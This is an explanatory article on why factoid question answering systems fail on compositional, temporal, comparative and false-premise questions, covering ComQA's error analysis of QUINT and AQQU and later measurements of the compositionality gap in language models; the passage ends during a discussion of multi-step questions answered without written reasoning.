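# Where factoid question answering fails: compositional, temporal and comparative questions

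## What is a factoid question, and what makes one complex?

A factoid question is a question whose answer is one or a few entities, dates or numbers. Examples are "Where was Einstein born?" and "When did Trenton become New Jersey's capital?" This definition comes from *ComQA* (Abujabal, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2018), which took it from *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000). Programs have answered such questions since at least 1961, when a system called BASEBALL matched questions about baseball games against a small database of results (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

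*ANTIQUE* (2019), a test collection for non-factoid questions, describes them as open-ended questions that call for descriptions, opinions or explanations, mostly a passage long. It contrasts "what is the reason for life?" with the factoid question "At what age did Rossini stop writing opera?" Failures are easier to identify on factoid questions because a grader can check an age or a name against a list, whereas two good explanations may not share a sentence.

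A simple factoid question asks for one property of one entity, and a single lookup answers it. Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022), in *Mintaka*, call a question complex when it requires some operation beyond a single lookup. "What movie had a higher budget, Titanic or Men in Black?" takes two lookups and a comparison, though the answer is only a title. The question types below follow ComQA, a dataset of real users' questions.

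### The question types as operations on a table

Six real films are enough to show every type.

| Film | Director | Star | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | Steven Spielberg | Roy Scheider | 1975 |
| Apollo 13 | Ron Howard | Tom Hanks | 1995 |
| Saving Private Ryan | Steven Spielberg | Tom Hanks | 1998 |
| Cast Away | Robert Zemeckis | Tom Hanks | 2000 |
| Minority Report | Steven Spielberg | Tom Cruise | 2002 |
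| The Terminal | Steven Spielberg | Tom Hanks | 2004 |

r(e) is the result of following relation r from entity e, so director(Jaws) is Steven Spielberg. F is the set of all six films, S is the set of films Spielberg directed, and H is the set of films with Hanks. An operator is a step that computes on sets like these.

| Type | Question | Operation | Answer from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Who directed Jaws? | r(e) | Steven Spielberg |
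| Nested | Which films did the director of Jaws make? | r₂(r₁(e)) | Jaws, Saving Private Ryan, Minority Report, The Terminal |
| Intersection | Which Spielberg films star Tom Hanks? | S ∩ H | Saving Private Ryan, The Terminal |
| Explicit time | Which Hanks film came out in 2000? | filter(H, year = 2000) | Cast Away |
| Implicit time | Which films did Spielberg make after Apollo 13 came out? | filter(S, year > year(Apollo 13)) | Saving Private Ryan, Minority Report, The Terminal |
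| Relative time | Which film did Spielberg release this year? | filter(S, year = now) | Saving Private Ryan in 1998, The Terminal in 2004 |
| Latent time | How many films has Spielberg made? | count(filter(S, year ≤ now)) | 2 at the end of 1998, 4 at the end of 2004 |
| Comparative | Which films are newer than Cast Away? | filter(F, year > year(Cast Away)) | Minority Report, The Terminal |
| Superlative | What is the newest Hanks film? | argmax(H, year) | The Terminal |
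| Ordinal | What was Spielberg's second film? | item 2 of sort(S, year) | Saving Private Ryan |
| False premise | When did Ron Howard make Jaws? | year({Jaws} ∩ films by Howard) | ∅ (nothing) |

Compositional questions are either nested or intersection questions. To answer either kind, a system answers simpler questions and combines the results. In a nested question, the system needs the answer to one simpler question before it can ask the next. To list the films of the director of *Jaws*, for example, it must first find Spielberg, the "bridge entity", whom the question doesn't name. Nested questions are called "multi-hop" in other datasets. *Lambda Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, 2013) gives a compact notation for this step. PlaceOfBirth.Seattle is the set of people born in Seattle, and Children.PlaceOfBirth.Seattle is the set of people who had a child born there. Formally,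 b.u contains every x for which at least one y in u stands in relation b to x, and that y is the bridge entity.

An intersection question has conditions that a system can check separately and in any order. If the system ignores one of them, an error called a dropped constraint, it returns too many answers. In this example, it returns four Spielberg films when only two are correct.

The two kinds combine freely. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, work through a question about a city that hosted the Euro 2012 football tournament and is also the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. Two authors fit the title, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski, so the nested half yields two birthplaces and the second condition picks one:

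({Cardiff} ∪ {Lviv}) ∩ {Warsaw, Kiev, Lviv, …} = {Lviv}

A system that had kept only Follett after the first step would have ended with nothing.

Time conditions differ in where the date comes from. An explicit condition states the date. An implicit one names an event that the system has to date first, as in "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?", an example from *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of temporal question answering. In a database, this becomes a join, which matches rows from two tables. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) joins a table of Olympic Games with a table of national leaders, by country and overlapping dates, to build a question about the president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. Relative conditions ("current", "two days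 ago") depend on when the question is asked; *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark for temporal reasoning, classifies them as implicit. Latent conditions have no time word. "Who is the US president?" looks like a simple question, but its correct answer changes every few years. Questions that ask for a time, like the one about Trenton, also count as temporal, though one lookup is often enough to answer them.

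Comparative, superlative and ordinal questions all need a number for every candidate. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) defines 13 operators for decomposing questions. Its superlative operator, for example, takes a set of entities and a matching set of numbers, and returns the entities whose number is highest or lowest. An ordinal question needs the whole ranking, or at least the first k places.

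Benchmarks define "comparison" differently. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta, uses the word for questions about two named entities, such as "who started performing earlier, Adele or Ed Sheeran?" Two lookups are enough to answer that question. ComQA's "Which rivers in Europe are longer than the Rhine?" requires the length of every candidate river in Europe. A good score on the first kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do on the second.

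The superlative in the list above gives the wrong answer, because Hanks has made many films since The Terminal, including Bridge of Spies (2015), also with Spielberg. That one missing row affects the superlative more than the intersection S ∩ H. The intersection loses an answer, but the two films it returns are correct, whereas the superlative returns only one answer, so an error leaves it with no correct answer at all.

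The last group is questions with a false premise. The correct answer to "Who was the first human being on Mars?" is the empty set. A false premise can also be plausible. One of ComQA's examples of an explicit time is a question about the winner of the 1994 World Series, which a players' strike had cancelled. However, an empty result shows that there is no answer only if the source is complete. The film table returns nothing for "Which Zemeckis film stars Michael J. Fox?", even though Back to the Future is a correct answer.

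### Three ways to find the answer

The oldest way to answer a factoid question is to translate it into a formal query and run it on a knowledge base, which stores facts as entity, relation and value. *Complex Temporal Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Jia, Pramanik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example ⟨Barack Obama, child, Malia Obama⟩. Dates are often attached to a fact as qualifiers. For example, the fact that Obama held the position of president has a start date of 20 January 2009 and an end date of 20 January 2017. The machine executes the query exactly, so errors come from the translation or from gaps in the data.

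Translating a question into a query requires different things for different types of question. A nested question requires finding the right relations and chaining them in the right order, while an intersection requires including every condition in the query. A time condition requires finding the qualifiers that hold the dates and comparing the intervals. Jia and colleagues give the example "where did obama's children study when he became president?", which needs a chain from Obama to his daughters to their schools, and then a check on which school's dates include the start of the presidency (Sidwell Friends School, 2009 to 2016). Comparatives, superlatives and ordinals require the right attribute and the right sort direction. In SPARQL, a common query language for knowledge bases, a short query can then express the superlative by sorting on the attribute and keeping the first row. For a false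 premise, the query has to keep the impossible condition, because a looser query would return an answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever ranks passages by their relevance to the question, and a language model writes an answer from a prompt containing the question and the top few passages. A nested question may require a second search using what the first one found, because the passage with the second fact mentions Spielberg and the question does not. For an intersection, the system needs evidence on both conditions for the same candidate. For a time condition, it needs text about the right period, and the model must relate "today" in an article to the article's publication date. When a question has a false premise, the model must answer "none" even if the passages contain something close to what was asked.

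Retrieving passages works badly for ranking questions unless someone has already written the answer down. Talmor and Berant relied on such written answers, sending superlative questions to the search engine whole because extracting a list of entities from the web with a number for each was too cumbersome. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the retriever returning a fixed number of passages when the question requires finding all the relevant ones. In *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (2026), a test on research papers about a type of solar cell, eight passages of 300 words covered less than 5% of the papers needed for list, maximum and count questions, and accuracy on those questions was 0%.

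One remedy combines the two approaches. In *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025) turn the documents into a structured store in advance, then translate each question into a query over it. Queries can still fail, however. In the solar-cell test, models with access to a database got only 5–6% of trend questions right, because the database had no built-in median and the models used the average instead.

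The third way is recall, in which the model answers from its weights, the numbers fixed in training, without consulting documents. Jurafsky and Martin call this "closed book". A model can answer wrongly even when its weights hold the fact, and its weights hold no record of what happened after training. For a nested question, it must recall one fact and use the result to recall another. For an intersection, it must find an entity that meets both conditions, though a famous entity that meets only one may be easier to recall. For a question with a time condition, it must choose among values that were each true at some time. For a superlative or an ordinal, it must recall either the answer as a single fact or every candidate with its number. For a question with a false premise, it must detect that there is nothing to recall, but it can always produce a plausible name instead.

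Systems often mix the three. For a question about the political parties of the most densely populated country, Wolfson and colleagues suggest that a system could find the country with a database query and its parties with a model that reads text.

### Written and latent reasoning

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it combine facts in two ways, one of which is written reasoning, or chain of thought. If asked which films the director of Jaws made, the model can first write "The director of Jaws is Steven Spielberg" and continue from there. The bridge entity, Spielberg, is then part of the input, and only a simple question about him remains. Reasoning that a chat product hides from its user still counts as written, because the model generated it as text.

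The model can also start listing the films immediately. It then has to identify Spielberg and use that result internally, without first writing his name, which is called latent reasoning. Each piece of text passes through a fixed number of layers, so both steps must happen within those layers and in a usable order. A model may fail a question this way but answer it correctly when it can write out the steps, even with the same facts in its weights, so a test result means little unless we know whether the model could write before it answered.

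### Scoring an answer

Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system returned. Suppose a system is asked "Which Spielberg films star Tom Hanks?", ignores the actor and returns all four Spielberg films. The gold answer, the one the test counts as correct, is Saving Private Ryan and The Terminal.

- Precision = 2/4 = 0.5
- Recall = 2/2 = 1
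- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67
- Exact match = 0, because the returned set differs from the gold set

Unlike exact match, F1 gives partial credit. A system that drops constraints should have much higher recall than precision. The usual formulas for precision and recall don't work when the gold answer is empty, so Abujabal and colleagues set both to 1 if the system returns nothing and to 0 otherwise.

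Text answers are also hard to grade automatically. Voorhees and Tice pointed out that answers, unlike documents, have no identifiers, which makes a reusable test fundamentally harder to build for question answering than for document retrieval. "Spielberg" and "Steven Spielberg" are the same answer but don't match exactly. A common substitute for exact match, token F1, counts shared words. It gives "Spielberg" 0.67 when the gold answer is "Steven Spielberg", but it also gives "Tom Cruise" 0.5 when the gold answer is "Tom Hanks". Yang and colleagues instead had language models judge any answer that did not match exactly. They scored a correct answer 1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1, so that "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer.

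## Where did the systems of 2018 fail on real users' questions?

By 2017, the best programs for translating questions into knowledge-base queries scored about 50 out of 100 on WebQuestions, a widely used benchmark. Its 5,810 questions, such as "what college did john stockton go to?", came from Google's search suggestions, and paid crowd workers answered them. Abujabal and colleagues objected that questions collected from a search engine are biased towards the simple ones it can already handle. In 2018 they instead built ComQA from WikiAnswers, a website where people ask other people questions, often because no search engine could answer them.

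### From 763 million questions to 11,214

Abujabal and colleagues started from an existing copy of WikiAnswers, in which users had marked duplicate questions. Each group of duplicates is a cluster.

| Step | Questions left | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of WikiAnswers | 763 million | 30 million |
| Remove "why" questions, questions about differences or advantages, and those under 3 or over 20 words | 21 million | 6.1 million |
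| Draw 15,000 clusters from each of four classes | 482,000 | 60,000 |
| Read one question per cluster and remove unclear and non-factoid ones | 13,700 | 2,100 |
| Split clusters into true paraphrases | 13,700 | 6,400 |
| Collect answers and drop clusters without agreement | 11,214 | 4,834 |

The four classes in the third step were questions that mention a time, make a comparison, name one entity or name several. Software did the sorting, and the team discarded clusters that fitted none of the classes.

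The users' clusters were unreliable. One mixed questions about who Henry VII's oldest son was, who his second son was and when the oldest died. To separate such questions, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, voted on whether two questions meant the same thing, with five votes per pair. All five agreed on 66% of the 18,890 pairs. Three workers then searched the web for the answer to one question from each cleaned cluster, and the team kept an answer if at least two of them had given it. The team dropped about 1,600 clusters for which no two workers agreed. For example, the three workers answered "Who do the people in Iraq worship?" with Allah, Islam and Mohamed.

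The team classified 300 random ComQA questions by hand, and 100 from WebQuestions for comparison.

| Type | ComQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 32% (18% intersection, 14% nested) | 2% |
| Temporal | 24% (8% restrict the time, 16% ask for a time) | 7% |
| Comparison | 29% (14% superlative, 14% ordinal, 1% comparative) | 2% |

Some questions belong to more than one type. "What country has the highest population in the year 2008?" is both temporal and superlative. In the ComQA sample, 56% of the questions were complex and 44% were simple.

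The ComQA percentages don't measure how often people ask complex questions. The team drew the same number of clusters from each of its four classes, so questions about times and comparisons were guaranteed a share no matter how rare they were on WikiAnswers. The WebQuestions column is more informative, because a system could fail every question of all three types there and lose at most 11 points.

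### How AQQU and QUINT build a query

Abujabal and colleagues trained five existing systems on ComQA questions and tested them on 2,243 others. The two best, QUINT and AQQU, query Freebase, a knowledge base of about 2.9 billion facts that Google discontinued in 2015. Each system generates many candidate queries for a question, ranks them with a classifier trained on questions with known answers, and runs the top-ranked one.

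AQQU, which Bast and Haussmann (2015) introduced in *More Accurate Question Answering on Freebase*, has only three query templates, all made by hand. The first follows one relation from an entity to the answer, as in "who invented scrabble?" The second passes through an intermediate node, because Freebase represents a job or a film role as a node linked to everyone and everything involved. The third attaches a second entity to that node, as in "what character does ellen play in finding nemo?" AQQU's co-author Haußmann (2017) reports in *Towards Precise and Convenient Semantic Search on Text and Knowledge Bases* that the system generates 356 candidate queries for this question, only one of them correct. It ranks them using 23 features, such as how well the words match the relations and how much of the question the query accounts for.

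None of the three templates can chain two separate relations, so the candidates for a nested question usually don't include the correct query. *Extended Question Answering on Freebase* (Urban, 2016), a bachelor's thesis from the group that made AQQU, reports that when asked who the wife of the president of the United States is, AQQU ignores the word "wife" and returns the president. AQQU also treats superlatives as ordinary adjectives.

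QUINT learns its templates from questions paired with answers. *Automated Template Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Abujabal, Yahya and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the question "Which actress played character Amy Squirrel on Bad Teacher?", whose answer is Lucy Punch. QUINT finds the smallest set of facts in Freebase that connects the character, the film and Lucy Punch, then turns these facts into a query by replacing Lucy Punch with a variable. It matches words in the question to parts of the query, using a lexicon extracted from 500 million web pages. Finally, it removes the specific names and relations, leaving a grammatical pattern paired with a query pattern. QUINT learned 1,296 such templates from the 3,778 training questions of WebQuestions.

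A new question matches a template if part of its grammatical structure has the same shape. "Which popular actress played role Phoebe on Friends" matches the template above, and QUINT skips "popular" because Freebase has no corresponding fact. That is harmless here, but QUINT could also skip a word that restricts the answer, such as "American". To apply that restriction, it would need another template that covers the extra word, and would have to rank the resulting query above the one that skips it.

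QUINT can also split a question at a conjunction or a relative clause, answer the parts separately and intersect the results. On 150 WikiAnswers questions with several clauses, QUINT scored 49.2 and AQQU scored 27.8. When the researchers split the questions for AQQU by hand and combined its answers using QUINT's method, AQQU reached 46.7, so most of AQQU's deficit came from not splitting the questions. Neither system could sort, which questions with superlatives or ordinals require.

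### The scores

All the scores below are averages over questions, out of 100.

| System | ComQA precision | ComQA recall | ComQA F1 | WebQuestions F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUINT (2017) | 21.2 | 38.4 | 22.4 | 51.0 |
| AQQU (2015) | 20.7 | 37.6 | 21.6 | 49.4 |
| Rule-based parser (2013) | 13.7 | 20.1 | 12.0 | 35.7 |
| Imitation-learning parser (2015) | 10.7 | 15.4 | 10.6 | 49.7 |
| Search over facts extracted from web pages (2013) | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | – |

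Missing entities explain little of the drop in scores from WebQuestions to ComQA. The answers to 7% of ComQA questions have no entry in Freebase, so a system using Freebase could still score 93. The web-based system came last because its extracted facts were so incomplete. It did answer a question about the highest mountain in Washington state that the Freebase systems missed, since web pages state that answer directly.

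A rough calculation suggests that complex questions contributed little to the systems' scores. Suppose a system kept its WebQuestions score on the 43.7% of ComQA questions that are simple and scored zero on the rest. QUINT would score 0.437 × 51.0 ≈ 22.3 and AQQU 0.437 × 49.4 ≈ 21.6, almost exactly their real scores. The agreement is partly luck, because both systems earned partial credit on some complex questions and so must have done worse on the simple ones than the calculation assumes. The calculation is also far off for the imitation-learning parser, giving 21.7 when the real score was 10.6.

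ComQA is also harder than WebQuestions in other ways. About 8% of its questions are telegraphic, like "Neyo first album?", and 4% have no answer, while the WebQuestions sample had neither kind. Complexity is probably still the main reason for the fall, but the two averages alone can't prove it.

### One hundred failed questions

Abujabal and colleagues inspected 100 questions that the two best systems had failed and assigned each failure to one of four causes.

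| Cause | QUINT | AQQU |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional (facts or conditions not combined) | 39% | 43% |
| Comparison ignored | 31% | 26% |
| Time condition ignored | 19% | 22% |
| Entity not recognised | 11% | 9% |

The compositional failures include both nested and intersection questions. For "What did Julius Caesar's father work as?", the two systems returned Caesar's father. They had found the bridge entity but had not followed the second relation, from him to his occupation. The gold answer to "John Travolta and Jamie Lee Curtis starred in this movie?" is *Perfect*, but the systems returned films with Curtis whether or not Travolta was in them.

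QUINT's failure on the Travolta question is surprising, because it could split questions at a conjunction. In the 2017 test it had correctly answered "which movie starred woody harrelson and wesley snipes?", which has the same logical form. The ComQA question puts the names first and is worded like a statement. QUINT depends on a question's grammatical structure, so this wording may have caused the failure. If so, a system can have the right operator and still fail because the wording doesn't trigger it.

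For "Who won the Oscar for Best Actress in 1986?", both systems returned all the winners and ignored the year. Recognising "1986" as a date was the easier part, since programs that do this already worked reasonably well. Questions that only imply a date take more steps. To answer "Who was the president of the US during Vietnam war?", a system has to look up the war's dates, which Abujabal and colleagues give as 1 November 1955 to 30 April 1975, then find the dates of each president's term and check which terms overlap with the war. Freebase attaches many different dates to a politician, and picking the right ones is also difficult.

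On comparison questions, both systems returned the candidates unsorted. They listed Julie Andrews's films when asked for her first film, and Washington's cities when asked for the largest. A correct query would have sorted the films by release date and the cities by size.

In the last group, the system never found the right starting point. In a question about when the Mexican Revolution ended, QUINT recognised "Mexican" instead of "Mexican Revolution". It could not build a query for "What is the first real movie that was produced in 1903?" because the question names no entity and every template needs one.

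### Why recall was higher than precision

As the Spielberg example showed, ignoring a condition lowers precision but not recall, and a longer list lowers precision further. Suppose a system returns 20 winners for the question about the 1986 Oscar, one of them right:

- Precision = 1/20 = 0.05
- Recall = 1/1 = 1
- F1 = 2 × 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.10

QUINT's average recall on ComQA was 38.4% and its average precision was 21.2%. Abujabal and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the systems often answered a looser question than the user had asked. When a system returns the correct answer along with 19 wrong ones, its recall on that question is 100% and its precision is 5%. About 18 such questions in every 100 would produce the whole gap of 17 points.

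Readers who check the table may notice that QUINT's F1 looks too low. The harmonic mean of 21.2 and 38.4 is 27.3, but the reported F1 is 22.4. The researchers computed F1 for each question first and then averaged, which gives a different result. Three questions are enough to see it:

| What the system returned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 winners, one of them right | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
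| A wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The harmonic mean of 0.35 and 0.67 is 0.46, well above the mean F1 of 0.37. Low precision on a question pulls down its F1 however high the recall is. Averaging precision and recall across questions first hides this, because good precision on one question makes up for bad precision on another. The mean F1 can therefore never be higher than the F1 of the two means. AQQU's published results on WebQuestions have the same discrepancy, with a mean F1 of 49.4 against 54.5 for the F1 of the means.

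Those results also weaken the inference that the gap comes from dropped constraints. AQQU's recall was already higher than its precision on WebQuestions, at 60.4 against 49.6, though that benchmark has hardly any complex questions. A likely reason is that, as Haußmann notes, the crowd workers who supplied the gold answers gave only part of the correct answer to some questions, so a system that returns the full list loses precision. On Free917, a benchmark of mostly simple questions whose gold answers come from hand-written Freebase queries, Bast and Haussmann report the reverse, with a recall of 67.8 and a precision of 72.1.

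ComQA's gold answers could have the same defect, since workers may not finish a long list and the team kept only answers that at least two of three workers gave. Still, AQQU's recall was 1.8 times its precision on ComQA and only 1.2 times on WebQuestions. This difference and the lists of winners, films and cities that the researchers saw suggest that dropped constraints explain much of the gap, though not necessarily all of it.

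Some failures also don't show up in the gap between average precision and average recall. A system that stops halfway through a nested question, and returns Caesar's father when asked for the father's profession, has a precision and recall of 0, the same as a system that returns a random name. Unlike ignoring a second actor, a year or a superlative, this error adds nothing to the gap.

As a partial safeguard, QUINT's ranking takes the number of answers into account, because a very long list suggests that the query is missing a condition. But ranking only chooses among the queries a system has generated. If none of them can sort films by date, the best available query for Julie Andrews's first film still returns all her films.

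### Which type was hardest?

The error shares in the table roughly follow how common each question type is, so they don't show that compositional questions are hardest or temporal ones easiest. Compositional, comparison and temporal questions made up 32%, 29% and 24% of the ComQA sample, and 39%, 31% and 19% of QUINT's failures. A type's difficulty is the share of its questions that a system fails. If a system failed 256 of 320 compositional questions and 76 of 80 temporal ones, compositional errors would be more than three times as common, but the failure rate would be 80% for compositional questions and 95% for temporal ones. Abujabal and colleagues report no scores by type, so their data can't show which type was hardest.

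The order may even be the reverse. Two thirds of the temporal questions in the sample only ask for a date, as in "When did Trenton become New Jersey's capital?", and contain no time condition that a system could drop. Only 8% of the sample had an explicit or implicit condition, yet missing temporal constraints account for 19% of QUINT's failures and 22% of AQQU's. By this count, time conditions cause more than their share of errors. The 8% may be too low, though, because the breakdown has no separate entry for latent conditions like the one in "Who is the US president?" With 100 failures, the larger shares are uncertain by almost 10 percentage points either way, so the differences between QUINT and AQQU mean very little.

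Giving each failure a single label also hides overlaps. The researchers counted the question about the first film of 1903 as an entity error, but besides lacking an entity, it contains an ordinal and a year. Their example of an ordinal question, "When was Thomas Edison's first wife born?", is also nested, so a system that learned to sort would still fail it if it couldn't chain two relations.

A more serious problem is that the four causes account for very few failures on simple questions. Haußmann found that AQQU's errors on the simpler benchmarks came about equally from recognising entities, matching templates and relations, and ranking, but ComQA's error table has a category only for entity recognition. If AQQU fails about half of the simple questions, as its WebQuestions score suggests, and nearly all the complex ones, then simple questions should account for more than a quarter of its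 failures. Entity errors, the only category that fits most of these failures, account for 9%. The inspected questions may have been more complex than average, or some ranking and matching errors may have been given other labels. Abujabal and colleagues conclude that the systems of the time "can handle simple questions very well", which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of about 50 on WebQuestions. Allowing for the flawed gold answers does little to resolve this conflict, because Haußmann estimates that a perfect system could still score around 80 there.

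Abujabal and colleagues acknowledge that neither QUINT nor AQQU was designed for comparison questions, and add that they knew of no knowledge-base system that could handle them. Because the feature was missing, we can infer little from the 31% share of comparison errors about how hard it would be to add.

Some attempts to add such features already existed. *Question Answering over Knowledge Bases with Continuous Learning* (Abujabal, 2019) describes TEQUILA, an add-on for handling time conditions. Given "Which teams did Neymar play for before joining PSG?", it queries a system such as QUINT for his teams and for the date he joined PSG, then compares the dates itself.

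Urban's broader extension of AQQU, from 2016, takes the ten best candidate queries, looks for words in the question that they don't cover, and adds relations, sorting or date filters to cover them. Out of ten questions of each kind, it correctly answered seven nested questions, seven intersections, five questions with words such as "first" or "current", and only one superlative. It generated the correct query for seven of the ten superlatives but usually failed to choose it, ranking it about 12th on average.

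The extension also made AQQU worse at simple questions. Its accuracy on Free917 fell from 65.9% to 57.2% because the additional candidates created more opportunities for ranking errors. To fix this, Urban suggested adding features of the question, such as its number of words, to the ranking, or training a classifier to decide whether a question needs extending. To improve answers to superlative and temporal questions, he suggested training on datasets that contain them. Free917, which he had used to train the ranking, has very few complex questions.

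## How often does a model that knows two facts fail to combine them?

AQQU failed nested questions because none of its templates could chain two relations. A language model has no templates, so its failures on nested questions are harder to explain. It may not know one of the two facts, or it may know both and fail to combine them. Researchers tell these cases apart by asking the model each sub-question separately as well as the full question.

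### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of the second kind of failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong although it answers every sub-question correctly:

gap = (both sub-questions right, nested question wrong) / (both sub-questions right)

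Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 nested questions and their sub-questions, and each model answers a nested question correctly only when it knows both facts.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 500 | 800 |
| Nested question also right | 300 | 480 |
| Nested question wrong | 200 | 320 |
| Gap | 200/500 = 40% | 320/800 = 40% |

The larger model answers 180 more nested questions, but only because it knows more facts. It fails to combine them just as often.

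The gap between a model's accuracy on sub-questions and its accuracy on nested questions does not measure how often it fails to combine facts it knows. If a model correctly answers 90% of the first sub-questions and 90% of the second ones, and its errors are independent, it knows both facts for only 81% of the nested questions. Its accuracy would be 9 points lower on the nested questions even if it combined facts perfectly.

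Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, as Khandelwal and Pavlick recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). The models consistently failed questions whose parts they could answer, and the gap did not close as the models grew. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites this result to argue that scale alone does not solve the problem. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same pattern in three GPT-2 models of 124 to 774 million parameters. On people whose facts had never appeared in combination during training, all three correctly answered at least 93% of the single questions but only 1% of the two-step ones. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so these results are limited evidence of what happens at a larger scale.

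Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on newer models and found that it does shrink with size, though more and more slowly.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 41% | 31% |
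| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 49% | 18% |

Between Llama 3's 70-billion and 405-billion versions, the gap did not shrink at all.

These percentages average four tasks with 100 examples each, and two of the tasks are not factoid questions. One is adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and the other is giving the Spanish for a word's opposite. The Spanish task accepts only one opposite. For "bogus", the expected path is "authentic" and then "auténtico", so a model that goes through "genuine" may get no credit. The models also received no instructions and had to infer each task from ten example pairs, such as a national park and a capital city. Some of the remaining gap, including the 18% for o4-mini, could therefore come from the design of the test.

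### Correct answers that skip the bridge entity

A correct answer to a nested question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model completing a sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The sentence breaks off after "the country of". The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could reach this answer without 1984, because texts about Johansson often mention the United States. It could also ignore her and guess the United States because those words often follow "the country of".

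Such shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. Yang and colleagues checked Press and colleagues' dataset, Compositional Celebrities, against a large public collection of training text. For 7,415 of its 8,693 questions (85%), the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. For questions about the capital of the celebrity's country, the share was 100%.

Appearing together gives a model a chance to learn a shortcut, but doesn't show that it learned one. The share was also 100% for questions about the country's latitude, rounded to a whole number. A number like 52 can appear in a long document for many reasons, so the 85% probably overstates how many questions a model could answer this way.

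For their own dataset, SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues took pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and filtered them in several steps:

1. They chose well-known facts that texts rarely combine, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in literature.
2. They removed questions in which a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States, or in which another common relation leads to the same answer. The Johansson question fails this second test because she was also born in the United States.
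3. They removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. This cut about 100,000 questions to 7,232.
4. After testing a model, they discarded its correct answers if it also gave them when the question said only "the person" instead of a name.
5. They discarded answers in which the model wrote down the bridge entity first, since the aim was to test latent reasoning.

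The authors measure latent composability, the share of questions that a model answers correctly among those whose two facts it knows. This equals 1 minus the gap. Of the 41 models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

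The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions link their two facts through a year. If most had used a country instead, the same models would have appeared to combine facts well. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better on countries because training texts more often present facts about countries together. The country scores are based on at most 166 questions, while the year scores are based on thousands.

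When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it correctly answered 92.8% of the questions whose facts it knew, so it failed to combine known facts about 7% of the time. When it had to combine them latently, without written reasoning, it failed about 92% of the time. There were hardly any questions where latent reasoning succeeded and written reasoning failed. Larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning. On the questions whose facts both models knew, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4.

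To test how much the filtering mattered, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but without the safeguards. Latent composability was about three times higher on it. Part of that difference may come from the filters being too strict, because the fourth step discards only correct answers. If a model combined the facts for a question but could also have guessed the answer, its success is excluded, while failures on similar questions are still counted.

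The best evidence that models sometimes combine facts internally comes from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its training text is public, so Yang and colleagues could verify that no training sequence contained both the first entity and the answer. Among questions the model was unlikely to answer by guessing, it learned both facts for 110, and it answered 13 of these nested questions correctly at some point in training. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the two facts before the nested answer, as we would expect if it was combining them.

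*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) also found a large difference between answers with and without written reasoning in the leading models of the time, but noted that the difference might be shrinking as models grew.

### From two steps to four without written reasoning

By 2026, the best models could answer many nested questions without writing anything first. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested this with questions in which the answer to one part is a number needed for the next. One asks, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A question with one more step asks for the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, and the 37th state was Nebraska, whose flower is the goldenrod.

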